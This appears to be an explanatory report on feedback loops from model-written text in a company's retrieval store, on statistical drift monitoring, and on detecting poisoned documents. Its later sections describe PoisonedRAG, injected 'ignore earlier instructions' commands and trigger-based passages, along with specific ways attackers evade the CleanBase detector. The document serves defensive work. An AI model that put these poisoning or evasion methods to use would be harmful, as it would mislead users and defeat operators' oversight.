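Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a test by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models all strongly preferred AI writing. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But a model's extra preference for its own text was only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and the data make an extra preference much above 4 points unlikely. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

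Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 rewrite human passages without changing the facts, then score both versions. Both models preferred their own versions when asked about general quality. When asked how well a passage would help answer a question, as a RAG system might ask, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference, but LLaMA-2 still strongly preferred its own versions on one of the two question sets and preferred them less strongly on the other.

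In both experiments, the human and model texts covered the same facts, whereas Druck and Smith's articles contained the model's own answer to the question. If an article names the streamers the model would have picked anyway, the model can easily cite it for each one. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, which found that models had a large preference for their own text. The passages in that experiment repeated the answer each model would have given without them. Agreement with the model's answer therefore seems a better explanation than style, although nobody has yet separated the two in Druck and Smith's setup. If so, having a person reword the support summaries would not help much, because they would still contain the model's answer.

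### Model collapse through training

Researchers studied this kind of loop in training before they studied it in retrieval. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on the output of earlier versions and called the resulting decline model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes the two stages they identified. In early collapse, errors build up and the model drifts from the true distribution. In late collapse, low-frequency events disappear permanently. The errors can come from sampling, from a model's inability to represent its data fully, or from training that fails to find the best weights, and they carry over to the next generation.

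Later researchers disagreed about how much of this would happen outside a closed loop. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that error kept rising when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier training data, but stayed within a bound when it was added to the real data and earlier synthetic data. This was true of every model and dataset tested, including two small language models trained on short stories. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that two simplified statistical models collapse unless the data are kept over time or grow fast enough.

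Other results are less reassuring. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed for a type of regression that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of real and synthetic data and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyzes a statistical setting in which training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse. In that setting, training on a mixture keeps a model's output close to the original distribution only if developers carefully limit the synthetic data.

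Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for error that keeps getting worse, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that stops improving as data are added. A model whose error levels off too high has collapsed only in the second sense. Both sets of results can therefore be correct, and keeping real data can prevent error from growing continually even if the synthetic data still do some harm.

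Theoretical work from 2026 tries to establish how much real data is enough. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop in which new real data and new synthetic data arrive in every round and nobody discards anything. Let $\alpha$ be the real share of each new batch, and let $r$ describe how fast the model would improve on purely real data. After $t$ rounds, the distance between the model's distribution and the true one is at most about

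$$t^{-\min(r,\alpha)}.$$

(There is an extra logarithmic factor when $r = \alpha$.) The model therefore eventually approaches the true distribution even if most of the data are synthetic, but it may take a very long time. If $r = 0.5$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds when 25% of the data are real, and 1,024 times as many when 10% are. If the real data come from a biased sample and nobody corrects the bias, the model converges to the biased distribution instead. A support desk that hears mainly from large customers would have this problem even without synthetic data.

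Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that an earlier guarantee of stability was too optimistic because it used Euclidean distance. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outputs, and two models each spread their probability evenly over a different half. The models have no output in common, yet the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. Using a distance designed for probabilities, Marchi and colleagues find that the guarantee requires more human data than the earlier result implied.

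Their condition is sufficient for stability, but they don't show that it is necessary, so a system that falls short of it may still be stable. With 1,000 possible outputs and standard sampling, their formula requires more than two million human examples for each synthetic one, which is far too strict a target for a training mixture.

Keeping the original data works better for training than for retrieval, because a model in training can learn from the whole corpus while a RAG system passes on only a few chunks. Druck and Smith's Search pool kept every original, and most runs still collapsed. The support company can protect its next fine-tuned model by keeping the original tickets in the corpus, but those tickets do little for its RAG system's answers unless the retriever returns them. Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI-written references or making the search results more varied, but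 they haven't tested either.

### What a monitor could watch

Answer accuracy is a poor warning signal. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each and added AI-written articles one at a time until these made up 67% of the pool. With a standard keyword ranker, the AI-written articles filled 81% of the top ten results and received 87% of the citations, but accuracy only fell from 68.2% to 67.7%. One reason is that the articles were correct more often than the web pages (67% against 52%). The model that wrote the articles was told to make them rank well, so ordinary support summaries would probably fill the results more slowly.

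The variety of answers is more informative. The support company could ask the assistant a fixed set of questions every month, ten times each, and count the distinct words, the distinct products or fixes, and the pairs of answers with the same meaning. It should compare the results with answers drawn only from human-written documents, because some questions have only one correct answer and should always get it. Statistical tests can help distinguish a real decline in variety from chance. Druck and Smith's full simulations often cost $5 or more per question, but a monthly check needs only one round instead of 10 to 30.

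Another measure of variety is Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that are distinct. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, and saw Distinct-2 fall from 0.68 to 0.38. The drop depended mainly on how much of the data was synthetic. Using text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the data were synthetic, but not at all when half were real.

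The company should therefore also track how much of its material is self-authored. Yu and colleagues measure the AI-written share at three points: in the whole pool, in the top results and among the citations. Druck and Smith compare the share of citations that go to self-authored texts with those texts' share of the references:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{expected}}.$$

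If two of ten retrieved chunks are the assistant's own summaries but they receive half the citations, they are cited 150% more than expected. This figure can't be used alone, because it falls to zero once every retrieved chunk is self-authored. Calculating any of these shares also requires the store to record which texts its models wrote, because guessing from the wording is unreliable.

Loss of rare entities is harder to measure. By the formula at the start of this section, an item that belongs in 10% of answers will be missing from a set of ten answers about 35% of the time, even if nothing has changed. For a 1% item, the company would need about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It takes less work to list rare problems from the human-written tickets and ask about each one directly.

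The list should name specific problems, because counts for a broad category can hide a loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on a mixture of real pictures and the previous model's output, some of it deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had caused the classifier to mistake other items for bags and had made the actual bags less typical. Similarly, the number of summaries labelled "export problem" could stay level while the ones about the obscure format disappear.

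## How can a shift in a document collection be measured?

A list of rare problems only helps with losses that somebody thought to look for. A shift test can also pick up unexpected changes, because it compares the overall statistics of new text with those of a reference set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference set of trusted text.
2. Choose features, which are numbers or labels that describe each document, such as its length, topic or embedding.
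3. Group new documents into windows, such as all the summaries from one month.
4. Compute a distance between each window and the reference set.
5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold that clean text would rarely reach.

### Reference sets, features and windows

The reference set should contain the same kind of text as the window. If the support company compared its summaries with customers' tickets, the alarm would go off every month, because a model's summaries are shorter and tidier than what customers write. A few thousand early summaries that staff have checked against the tickets would work better. Without that check, the reference set could already contain poison, and more of the same poison would look normal.

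The reference set also shouldn't change with the store. Suppose the company compares each month only with the month before, and the share of summaries about one product rises by one percentage point every month. No single comparison looks unusual, but after a year the share is 12 points higher. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, compares each run with baselines from two windows of its history, partly to catch scores that decline very gradually. The support company could compare each month with both the previous month and a fixed reference set.

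A test can only reveal changes that affect the features it measures. In *Failing Loudly*, a study of shift detection in images, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out that when a method reduces data to a few numbers, the data can change while the numbers stay the same. They think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't offer their methods as a defence against worst-case attacks.

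If a language model assigns the features, such as a topic label for each summary, the labels can shift because the model changed. According to *MOSS*, a provider may replace the model behind a commercial service without notice. Żatuchin (2026) writes in *The Dice Roll Method* that even a fixed model version can behave differently after changes to the provider's servers. The company can check for this by relabelling the same few hundred old summaries each month. If their labels change, the cause is the labelling model.

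### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on a single number per document, such as length. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ be the share of reference documents with a value of at most $z$, and let $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ be the same share for the new window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_z \left| F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|.$$

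Suppose 60% of the reference summaries have at most 80 words, but only 45% of this month's do, and the gap is smaller at every other length. Then the largest gap is $D = 0.15$. With 1,000 summaries on each side, chance produces a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the lengths have almost certainly changed. With 100 on each side, that threshold rises to about 0.19, and a gap of 0.15 could easily be chance.

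An embedding contains hundreds of numbers, and testing each of them separately creates many opportunities for a false alarm. With 384 tests at the 5% level, about 19 would flag a change in clean text. Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. For a 384-number embedding, at least one test must then give a p-value below 0.00013. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed.)

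### The population stability index

Topics have no natural order, so the KS test doesn't suit them. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of documents in each category instead. If category $j$ has share $q_j$ in the reference set and $P_j$ in the new window,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

Suppose the company sorts its summaries into three topics:

| Topic | Reference share | New share | Contribution to the PSI |
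| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Billing | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Export | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Banks use the index to check whether current customers still resemble those used to develop a credit model. The usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. By this rule, the topics at the support desk have not changed much. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) examines the rule critically.

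The rule doesn't account for the number of documents. To estimate how much PSI chance alone would produce, the company can draw many random samples from the reference shares, each the size of the new window, and compute the PSI of each. The limit is the value that only 5% of the samples exceed. With three categories, it is roughly 6 divided by the number of new documents. For 50 new summaries, the limit is about 0.12, so a PSI of 0.063 could well be due to chance. For 1,000, the limit is about 0.006, so chance is very unlikely to explain a PSI ten times as large.

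Large collections create the opposite problem, because a test can detect changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers in each sample, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects the claim that nothing has changed.

They therefore propose a measure of effect size, which does not depend on the number of documents:

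$$\Gamma = \sum_j q_j \frac{|P_j - q_j|}{\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}}.$$

They suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The bank's half-point change scores 0.01. The change at the support desk scores 0.15, so it is significant under this rule but not under the PSI rule. Neither cutoff is based on evidence about support summaries, so the company has to decide how large a change is worth having a person investigate.

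The PSI also becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the two sets being compared. A product launched last week would cause this, so the company needs an "other" category that is not empty in the reference set.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings rather than one number or label at a time. It needs a kernel, a function that gives a similarity score for two embeddings. Rabanser and colleagues use

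$$k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma},$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set the scale $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the combined data. For reference embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and new embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

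In words, this is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the new window, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are roughly equal and the result is close to zero. If the new summaries are about something else, the similarity between the sets drops and the result rises. It can also rise when the summaries lose variety, as in collapse, because the new embeddings are unusually close to one another.

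An MMD value such as 0.02 means nothing without a comparison. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that the threshold for detecting a difference typically depends on the sample sizes, and *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values from different kernels are not comparable. A company that switches to a new embedding model therefore has to recalibrate its threshold.

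The usual solution is a permutation test. The company mixes the 1,000 reference embeddings with the 1,000 new ones, splits them at random into two sets of 1,000 and computes the MMD again. It repeats this 2,000 times to estimate how the MMD varies when the two sets differ only by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original MMD, it raises an alarm.

This works because the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary if nothing has changed, so shuffling them makes no difference. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the false positive rate is therefore guaranteed for finite samples, not just very large ones. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that the guarantee also holds with a limited number of random shuffles, so the company need not try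 every possible split.

The shuffling takes a lot of computation. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers an alternative that is hundreds of times faster but somewhat worse at detecting real differences.

The guarantee holds only if documents are interchangeable when nothing has changed, and support tickets often are not. One outage can produce 200 nearly identical tickets in a day. Shuffling spreads them over both sets, but in the actual data they all fall in one, so an ordinary outage looks like strong evidence of a shift. The company can reduce this problem by grouping near-duplicates before the test. Rabanser and colleagues leave shift detection in such streams, where neighbouring items are correlated, to future work.

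### How much has to change

Rabanser and colleagues altered image collections, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of a class, and counted how often each test detected the change. The table gives the detection rates for the best version of each approach at a 5% significance level. The first figure in each cell is for separate KS tests and the second for MMD, which they did not run on 10,000 images because of the computation involved.

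| Share of the images changed | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% / 26% | 54% / 44% | 66% / – |
| 50% | 53% / 41% | 72% / 60% | 85% / – |
| 100% | 64% / 53% | 84% / 78% | 86% / – |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. Both approaches struggled when only a tenth of the images had changed, and the researchers suggest looking for individual outliers in that case. The exact rates don't carry over to text, because the images were small and some of the changes were very faint. But both approaches would also struggle with text when only a small share of documents has changed, because the unchanged documents dilute the effect of the changed ones.

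Repeating a test also increases the number of false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false positive rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for monitoring language models that make decisions, deals with this by simulating entire streams of decisions without any shift. It sets its alarm levels so that at most 5% of those streams trigger an alarm. The support company could do the same by drawing simulated years of summaries from its reference set.

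### SynthSentry

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, combine several features into one score. Their method screens a corpus of unknown origin for model-written text before anyone trains on it. It uses three features, all of which should change as the share of model-written text rises:

- Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, computed over a moving stretch of text. It should fall, because model-written text tends to use a narrower vocabulary.
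- The n-gram tail describes how quickly frequency drops from common word sequences to rare ones. The drop should become steeper as rare sequences disappear.
- Perplexity variance measures how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is. They should disagree less about model-written text than about human writing.

The method computes each feature for every document and averages it over the corpus, leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of values so that a few malformed documents can't distort the result. Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that this trimming can also remove the evidence of synthetic documents when there are only a few.

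Let $f(C)$ be the three averages for a corpus $C$. From a reference sample of clean text, the method estimates the features' usual values $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$s(C) = \sqrt{(f(C)-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(C)-\mu)}.$$

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8 in clean text. A corpus 2 standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of about 2.1, because the features usually rise together, while a corpus 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of about 6.3.

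The paper's text calls this formula the squared distance, but the formula takes the square root. The difference matters to anyone who sets a threshold from a statistical table. If the features followed a normal distribution with known parameters, then in 5% of clean corpora the squared distance would exceed 7.8 and the distance would exceed 2.8. Someone who compared $s(C)$ with 7.8 would miss nearly every shift. The error does not affect the reported false positive rates, because Myakala and colleagues set their thresholds from data instead of a table.

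The first attempts at calibration used only 15 reference documents per domain. With so few, a feature can seem almost constant by chance, and inverting the covariance matrix then turns tiny deviations in that feature into enormous distances. Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage fixed this by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. The mixture is slightly biased but far more stable.

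The other problem was how to set the threshold. The naive method scores the same 15 documents used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and takes the 95th percentile as the threshold. The bootstrap method draws repeated samples from a separate pool of 100 clean documents, scores them, and takes the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. Myakala and colleagues tested both methods on 90 clean documents per domain, 30 in each of three runs. The percentages in the column headings are the target false positive rates.

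| Domain | Naive, 5% | Bootstrap, 5% | Naive, 1% | Bootstrap, 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General web prose | 10.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| News | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Encyclopedic | 21.1% | 4.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Legal contracts | 21.1% | 4.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Clinical notes | 21.1% | 4.4% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.1% |

In three of the six domains, the naive threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. Making it stricter barely helped, because with 15 scores the 95th and 99th percentiles are both close to the highest score. The bootstrap threshold stayed near its target in all six domains. With 90 documents per domain, chance could easily explain a difference such as 4.4% against 6.7%, but not a rate of 21.1%. The comparison of thresholds is the paper's most useful result for a company that builds its own monitor,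 because the naive threshold is an easy mistake to make with any of the tests above.

The detection results are weaker evidence. Myakala and colleagues built 36 small corpora with known shares of hand-written repetitive text and checked whether the scores ranked them correctly. The rank correlation was 0.930 for the full score and 0.969 for lexical diversity alone. Repetitive templates are easy to recognise by their vocabulary, so this test could not show whether the other two features help with fluent text.

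They also tried to separate 12 human-written documents from 12 that a small language model had written. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the last column, the perplexity feature used no model from the same family as the one that wrote the text.

| Model that wrote the text | All scoring models | Same family left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| distilgpt2 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
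| pythia-70m | 0.972 | 0.892 |
| opt-125m | 0.927 | 0.958 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 0.934 | 0.934 |

Repeated runs differed by 0.05 to 0.15, so the changes between the columns could all be noise. The models that wrote the text are far smaller than any a company would use in 2026, and better models may produce text that is harder to detect. Myakala and colleagues report false positive rates for the calibrated threshold, but not how many contaminated corpora it would catch.

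In a further experiment, they removed the highest-scoring parts of a contaminated corpus before fine-tuning a small model on eight invented facts. This did not improve the model's recall, which was already near perfect. Removing 75% of the corpus, more than the contaminated share, also deleted some of the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version of the test and from 87.5% to 62.5% in the other.

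The method assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection. Myakala and colleagues write that someone who knows the three features could keep vocabulary and rare sequences at normal levels in synthetic text, and that the score is not a security control. The domain texts in the false-alarm test, except for the source code, also came from templates, and real legal or clinical writing varies more.

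The support company would have to use SynthSentry differently, because a model wrote every summary in its store and testing for model-written text would reveal nothing new. If the company used approved summaries as the reference set, the same score would measure whether the writing has become more uniform since those summaries were approved.

### ProxyDrift

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses to monitor what users ask for in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent the developers from reading the queries, so a language model inside the protected environment labels each one on dimensions such as intent, formality and subject. The system tracks 21 dimensions in total, including directly measured properties such as length.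 Only the labels and measurements leave the environment.

For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes the Jensen-Shannon distance $d(P,O)$ between the shares in production, $P$, and the shares in a test set, $O$. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the PSI, stays finite when a category is missing from one side. The system then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and computes an alignment score:

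$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(P,O)}{\text{average distance after shuffling}}\right).$$

A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to production than a random rearrangement. The overall score averages the dimensions, giving less weight to those that mostly repeat information from others.

The developers' hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.284, while a synthetic set built from a week of production statistics scored 0.917. A judge model rated the product's accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it an average of 4.29 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the hand-made set had probably made the product look better than it was.

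ProxyDrift shuffles shares between categories, whereas a permutation test shuffles documents between collections. The alignment score therefore doesn't depend on the number of documents. The change from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 scores about 0.35 whether the company has 50 summaries or 50,000. The score measures the size of a difference but can't show whether the difference is due to chance.

Levit and colleagues leave retrieved documents and generated files to future work. Their approach would be easy to adapt, since a model could label summaries the same way it labels queries. But the labels need testing first, because the labelling model in an early version often confused similar categories. After Levit and colleagues merged some categories and rewrote the definitions, the average mismatch between a set of labels and the labels of a query generated from that set fell from 0.282 to 0.158.

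### Embedding drift in a single prompt

Some security tools use the word "drift" for something else. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare a suspect prompt $x'$ with a clean version $x$ of the same prompt:

$$\text{Drift}(x,x') = 1 - \cos(f(x), f(x')),$$

where $f$ gives the embedding. A large value suggests that somebody has inserted an instruction. On 51,603 pairs of emails, half of which contained an attack, accuracy was between 91% and 96% depending on the embedding model, with an average false positive rate of about 3%.

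This input filter checks single texts and does not measure change in a collection. It also needs a clean version of each text, which the support company doesn't have for its summaries. The company could compare each summary with its source ticket instead, but a summary that repeats an attacker's false claim would match the ticket well.

### Dilution, and what windows by source gain

Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that sufficed in a training experiment described in a later section. Suppose also that all 250 lie 3 standard deviations from the mean on some feature. The mean of the whole corpus then moves by

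$$\frac{250 \times 3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00075$$

standard deviations. If the reference set also has a million documents, chance alone makes the two means differ by about $\sqrt{2/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0014$. The poison's effect is about half the size of the noise, so a test on the mean has almost no chance of detecting it.

Now suppose all 250 came from one source, which supplied a batch of 1,000 documents. The mean of that batch shifts by $250 \times 3 / 1{,}000 = 0.75$ standard deviations. When the batch is compared with a reference sample of 1,000, the error is about 0.045, so the shift is nearly 17 times the error.

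In general, if $k$ poisoned documents lie $d$ standard deviations out in a window of $n$ documents, the ratio of effect to noise is

$$\frac{kd/n}{\sqrt{2/n}} = \frac{kd}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

Making the window 1,000 times smaller therefore increases the ratio by a factor of about 32, as long as all the poison stays inside it. Smaller windows require more tests, but correcting for them raises the detection threshold only modestly. With 1,000 batches and a Bonferroni correction, the effect has to be about four times the noise, so the test can still detect roughly 60 poisoned documents in a batch of 1,000.

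At the support desk, a source could be a customer account, a product line or the model version that wrote the summaries. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a similar but simpler check, which raises an immediate alarm when a large fraction of the retrieved text, such as 80%, suddenly comes from new or unverified sources.

An attacker can avoid these checks by using many sources. If 250 accounts each contribute a batch of 1,000 documents with one poisoned document in it, each batch moves by only 0.003 standard deviations. The example also assumes that the poison is unusual on a feature the company measures. Changing the window will not reveal a summary that is ordinary except for a lookalike web address.

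### Why a shift does not show harm

Many detectable shifts are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets should be random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers judged it harmless based on their check of the classifier's accuracy.

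A shift can also do harm without an attacker. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* gives the example of a legal assistant that cites rulings that no longer apply because a faulty update filled its document index with outdated case law. A shift test could give the same alarm for this as for many poisoned documents or a popular new product. Finding the reason for a change takes further investigation, as du Pisanie and colleagues say of the banks' measures.

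Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with a classifier trained to tell reference items from new ones. Someone then correctly labels the items that it most confidently classifies as new. If the monitored model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, the number of labelled examples needed was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the total sample. But the classifier itself needs plenty of data. When used as a shift detector, it detected only 21% of the changes with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000.

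After an alarm, the support company could have staff read the 50 summaries that such a classifier ranks as most distinctive and compare them with the original tickets. If the summaries correctly describe the new menu, the company can add them to the reference set. If several direct customers to an address that appears in no manual, the company has reason to investigate.

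## How are poisoned documents found in a retrieval store?

A search for poisoned documents can start from the two conditions an attack must meet. The retriever must return the poisoned document for the targeted question, and the document must then change the model's answer.

To be retrieved, a document needs an embedding close to the question's. If an attacker writes several documents for one question, their embeddings will therefore be close to one another. The documents may also repeat the question's wording. To change the answer, a poisoned document has to contain a claim that the clean documents don't, and the model has to give that claim more weight. This can leave a contradiction between documents, a conflict with what the model learned in training, or an unusual pattern inside the model as it answers.

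The standard test is PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2025), an attack that adds five documents to the store for each targeted question. Each document combines text that gets it retrieved with a passage that leads the model to the attacker's answer. The retrieval text is the question itself in the black-box version and text optimised against the retriever's embedding model in the white-box version.

*GuardRAG* (2026) reports that in 896 of 900 test cases, covering three attacks and three datasets, the poisoned documents were closer to one another than to the clean documents retrieved with them. In 862 cases, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned documents in a single group.

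### CleanBase

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use this closeness to sweep a whole store before anyone asks a question. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a nearest-neighbour graph. The method links each document to the ten others whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own.
2. Remove ordinary links. The method takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their similarities, and keeps only links above $\tau = \mu + 2.5\sigma$.
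3. Look for cliques. A clique is a group of at least three documents in which every document is linked to every other. The method flags every document in a clique.

Suppose the links in a store have a mean similarity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The threshold is then 0.80. The method removes the link between two manual pages on related topics, which have a similarity of 0.70. Five poisoned documents with pairwise similarities above 0.90 keep all ten links among them, so the method flags all five.

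When Jin and colleagues left out the second step, the false positive rate on one large store was 99.5%, because nearly every document belongs to some group of mutual neighbours.

They tested nine attacks on six stores, which held between 5,183 and 5.4 million documents, and ran two existing detectors on the same material. Meta's PromptGuard is a small model trained to recognise malicious prompts. DataSentinel is a model trained against injected commands that are repeatedly adjusted to evade it. Both read one document at a time. The table shows the average share of poisoned documents each detector missed, with false positive rates in the last row.

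| Attack | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain command to give a certain answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 0.3% | 0.0% | 30.6% |
| False claim that the task is finished, then a command | 0.8% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| Both of these tricks in one document | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Random mixture of the previous three | 2.0% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
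| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 35.6% | 98.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 44.8% | 97.2% |
| GASLITEing (passages optimised to match targeted questions) | 0.0% | 3.8% | 52.0% |
| Phantom (passages retrieved when a question contains a trigger) | 16.5% | 29.4% | 99.2% |
| False positive rate | 1.6–1.9% | 27.9% | 0.4% |

PromptGuard caught almost every explicit command, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the clean documents. DataSentinel rarely flagged clean documents, but it missed nearly all the PoisonedRAG documents, which state a false answer without giving a command. Prompt-injection detectors also had trouble detecting plausible false facts in agent memory.

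CleanBase relies on poisoned documents being similar to one another, whether or not they contain commands. White-box PoisonedRAG optimises each document separately to match the question, which makes them less similar. On Natural Questions, a benchmark whose store consists of Wikipedia passages, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the documents poisoned this way.

CleanBase's error rate also depends heavily on the embedding model. Against black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the poisoned documents with its default embedding model, 41.6% with a second and 92.6% with a third. The default was the model the retriever used in most of the tests. A company can't assume these error rates will hold with its own embeddings.

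Removing the flagged documents often stopped the attack. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 97% to 6%. Some of the remaining 6% probably wasn't caused by poison. On the same store, CleanBase removed every retrieved document planted by some of the simpler attacks, and the system still gave the attacker's answer to 3% or 4% of the questions. The success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions fell much less, from 91% to 73%.

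### Attackers who avoid cliques

An attacker who knows about CleanBase can make the poisoned documents less similar. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the part of each black-box PoisonedRAG document that gets it retrieved, making the versions as different as possible while preserving the meaning. CleanBase missed 20% of the documents on average, and the attack succeeded on 20% of questions. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 41% of the documents and the attack succeeded on 52% of questions.

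In a stronger version, the attacker also knew the detector's embedding model and optimised the documents to be close to the question but far from one another. CleanBase missed 96% of them. Average attack success was 37.3%, compared with 38.7% with no defence.

Jin and colleagues point out that evasion weakens the attack. On Natural Questions, making the white-box documents dissimilar lowered their success rate from 90% to 60% with no defence in place. CleanBase then lowered it by only another three points, to 57%.

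An attacker can evade the method more simply by planting only one or two documents per question, since a clique needs three. On FiQA, a store of financial texts, planting two documents instead of five lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 42% to 29%, and CleanBase did not lower it further. One document may be enough for a rare question at the support desk.

### Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right

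A false positive rate below 2% can still produce many false positives, because the Natural Questions store holds 2,681,468 clean documents. Jin and colleagues added 500 poisoned documents, five for each of 100 questions. The next table applies each detector's error rates for black-box PoisonedRAG to these numbers.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
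| CleanBase | About 48,000 | 452 | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard | About 963,000 | 481 | 0.05% |
| DataSentinel | About 19,000 | 4 | 0.02% |

(The DataSentinel row is the roughest, because Jin and colleagues estimated its false positive rate from a sample of 5,000 clean documents.)

Even with CleanBase, fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents is poisoned. At one minute per document, staff would need about 800 hours to read everything it flagged. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

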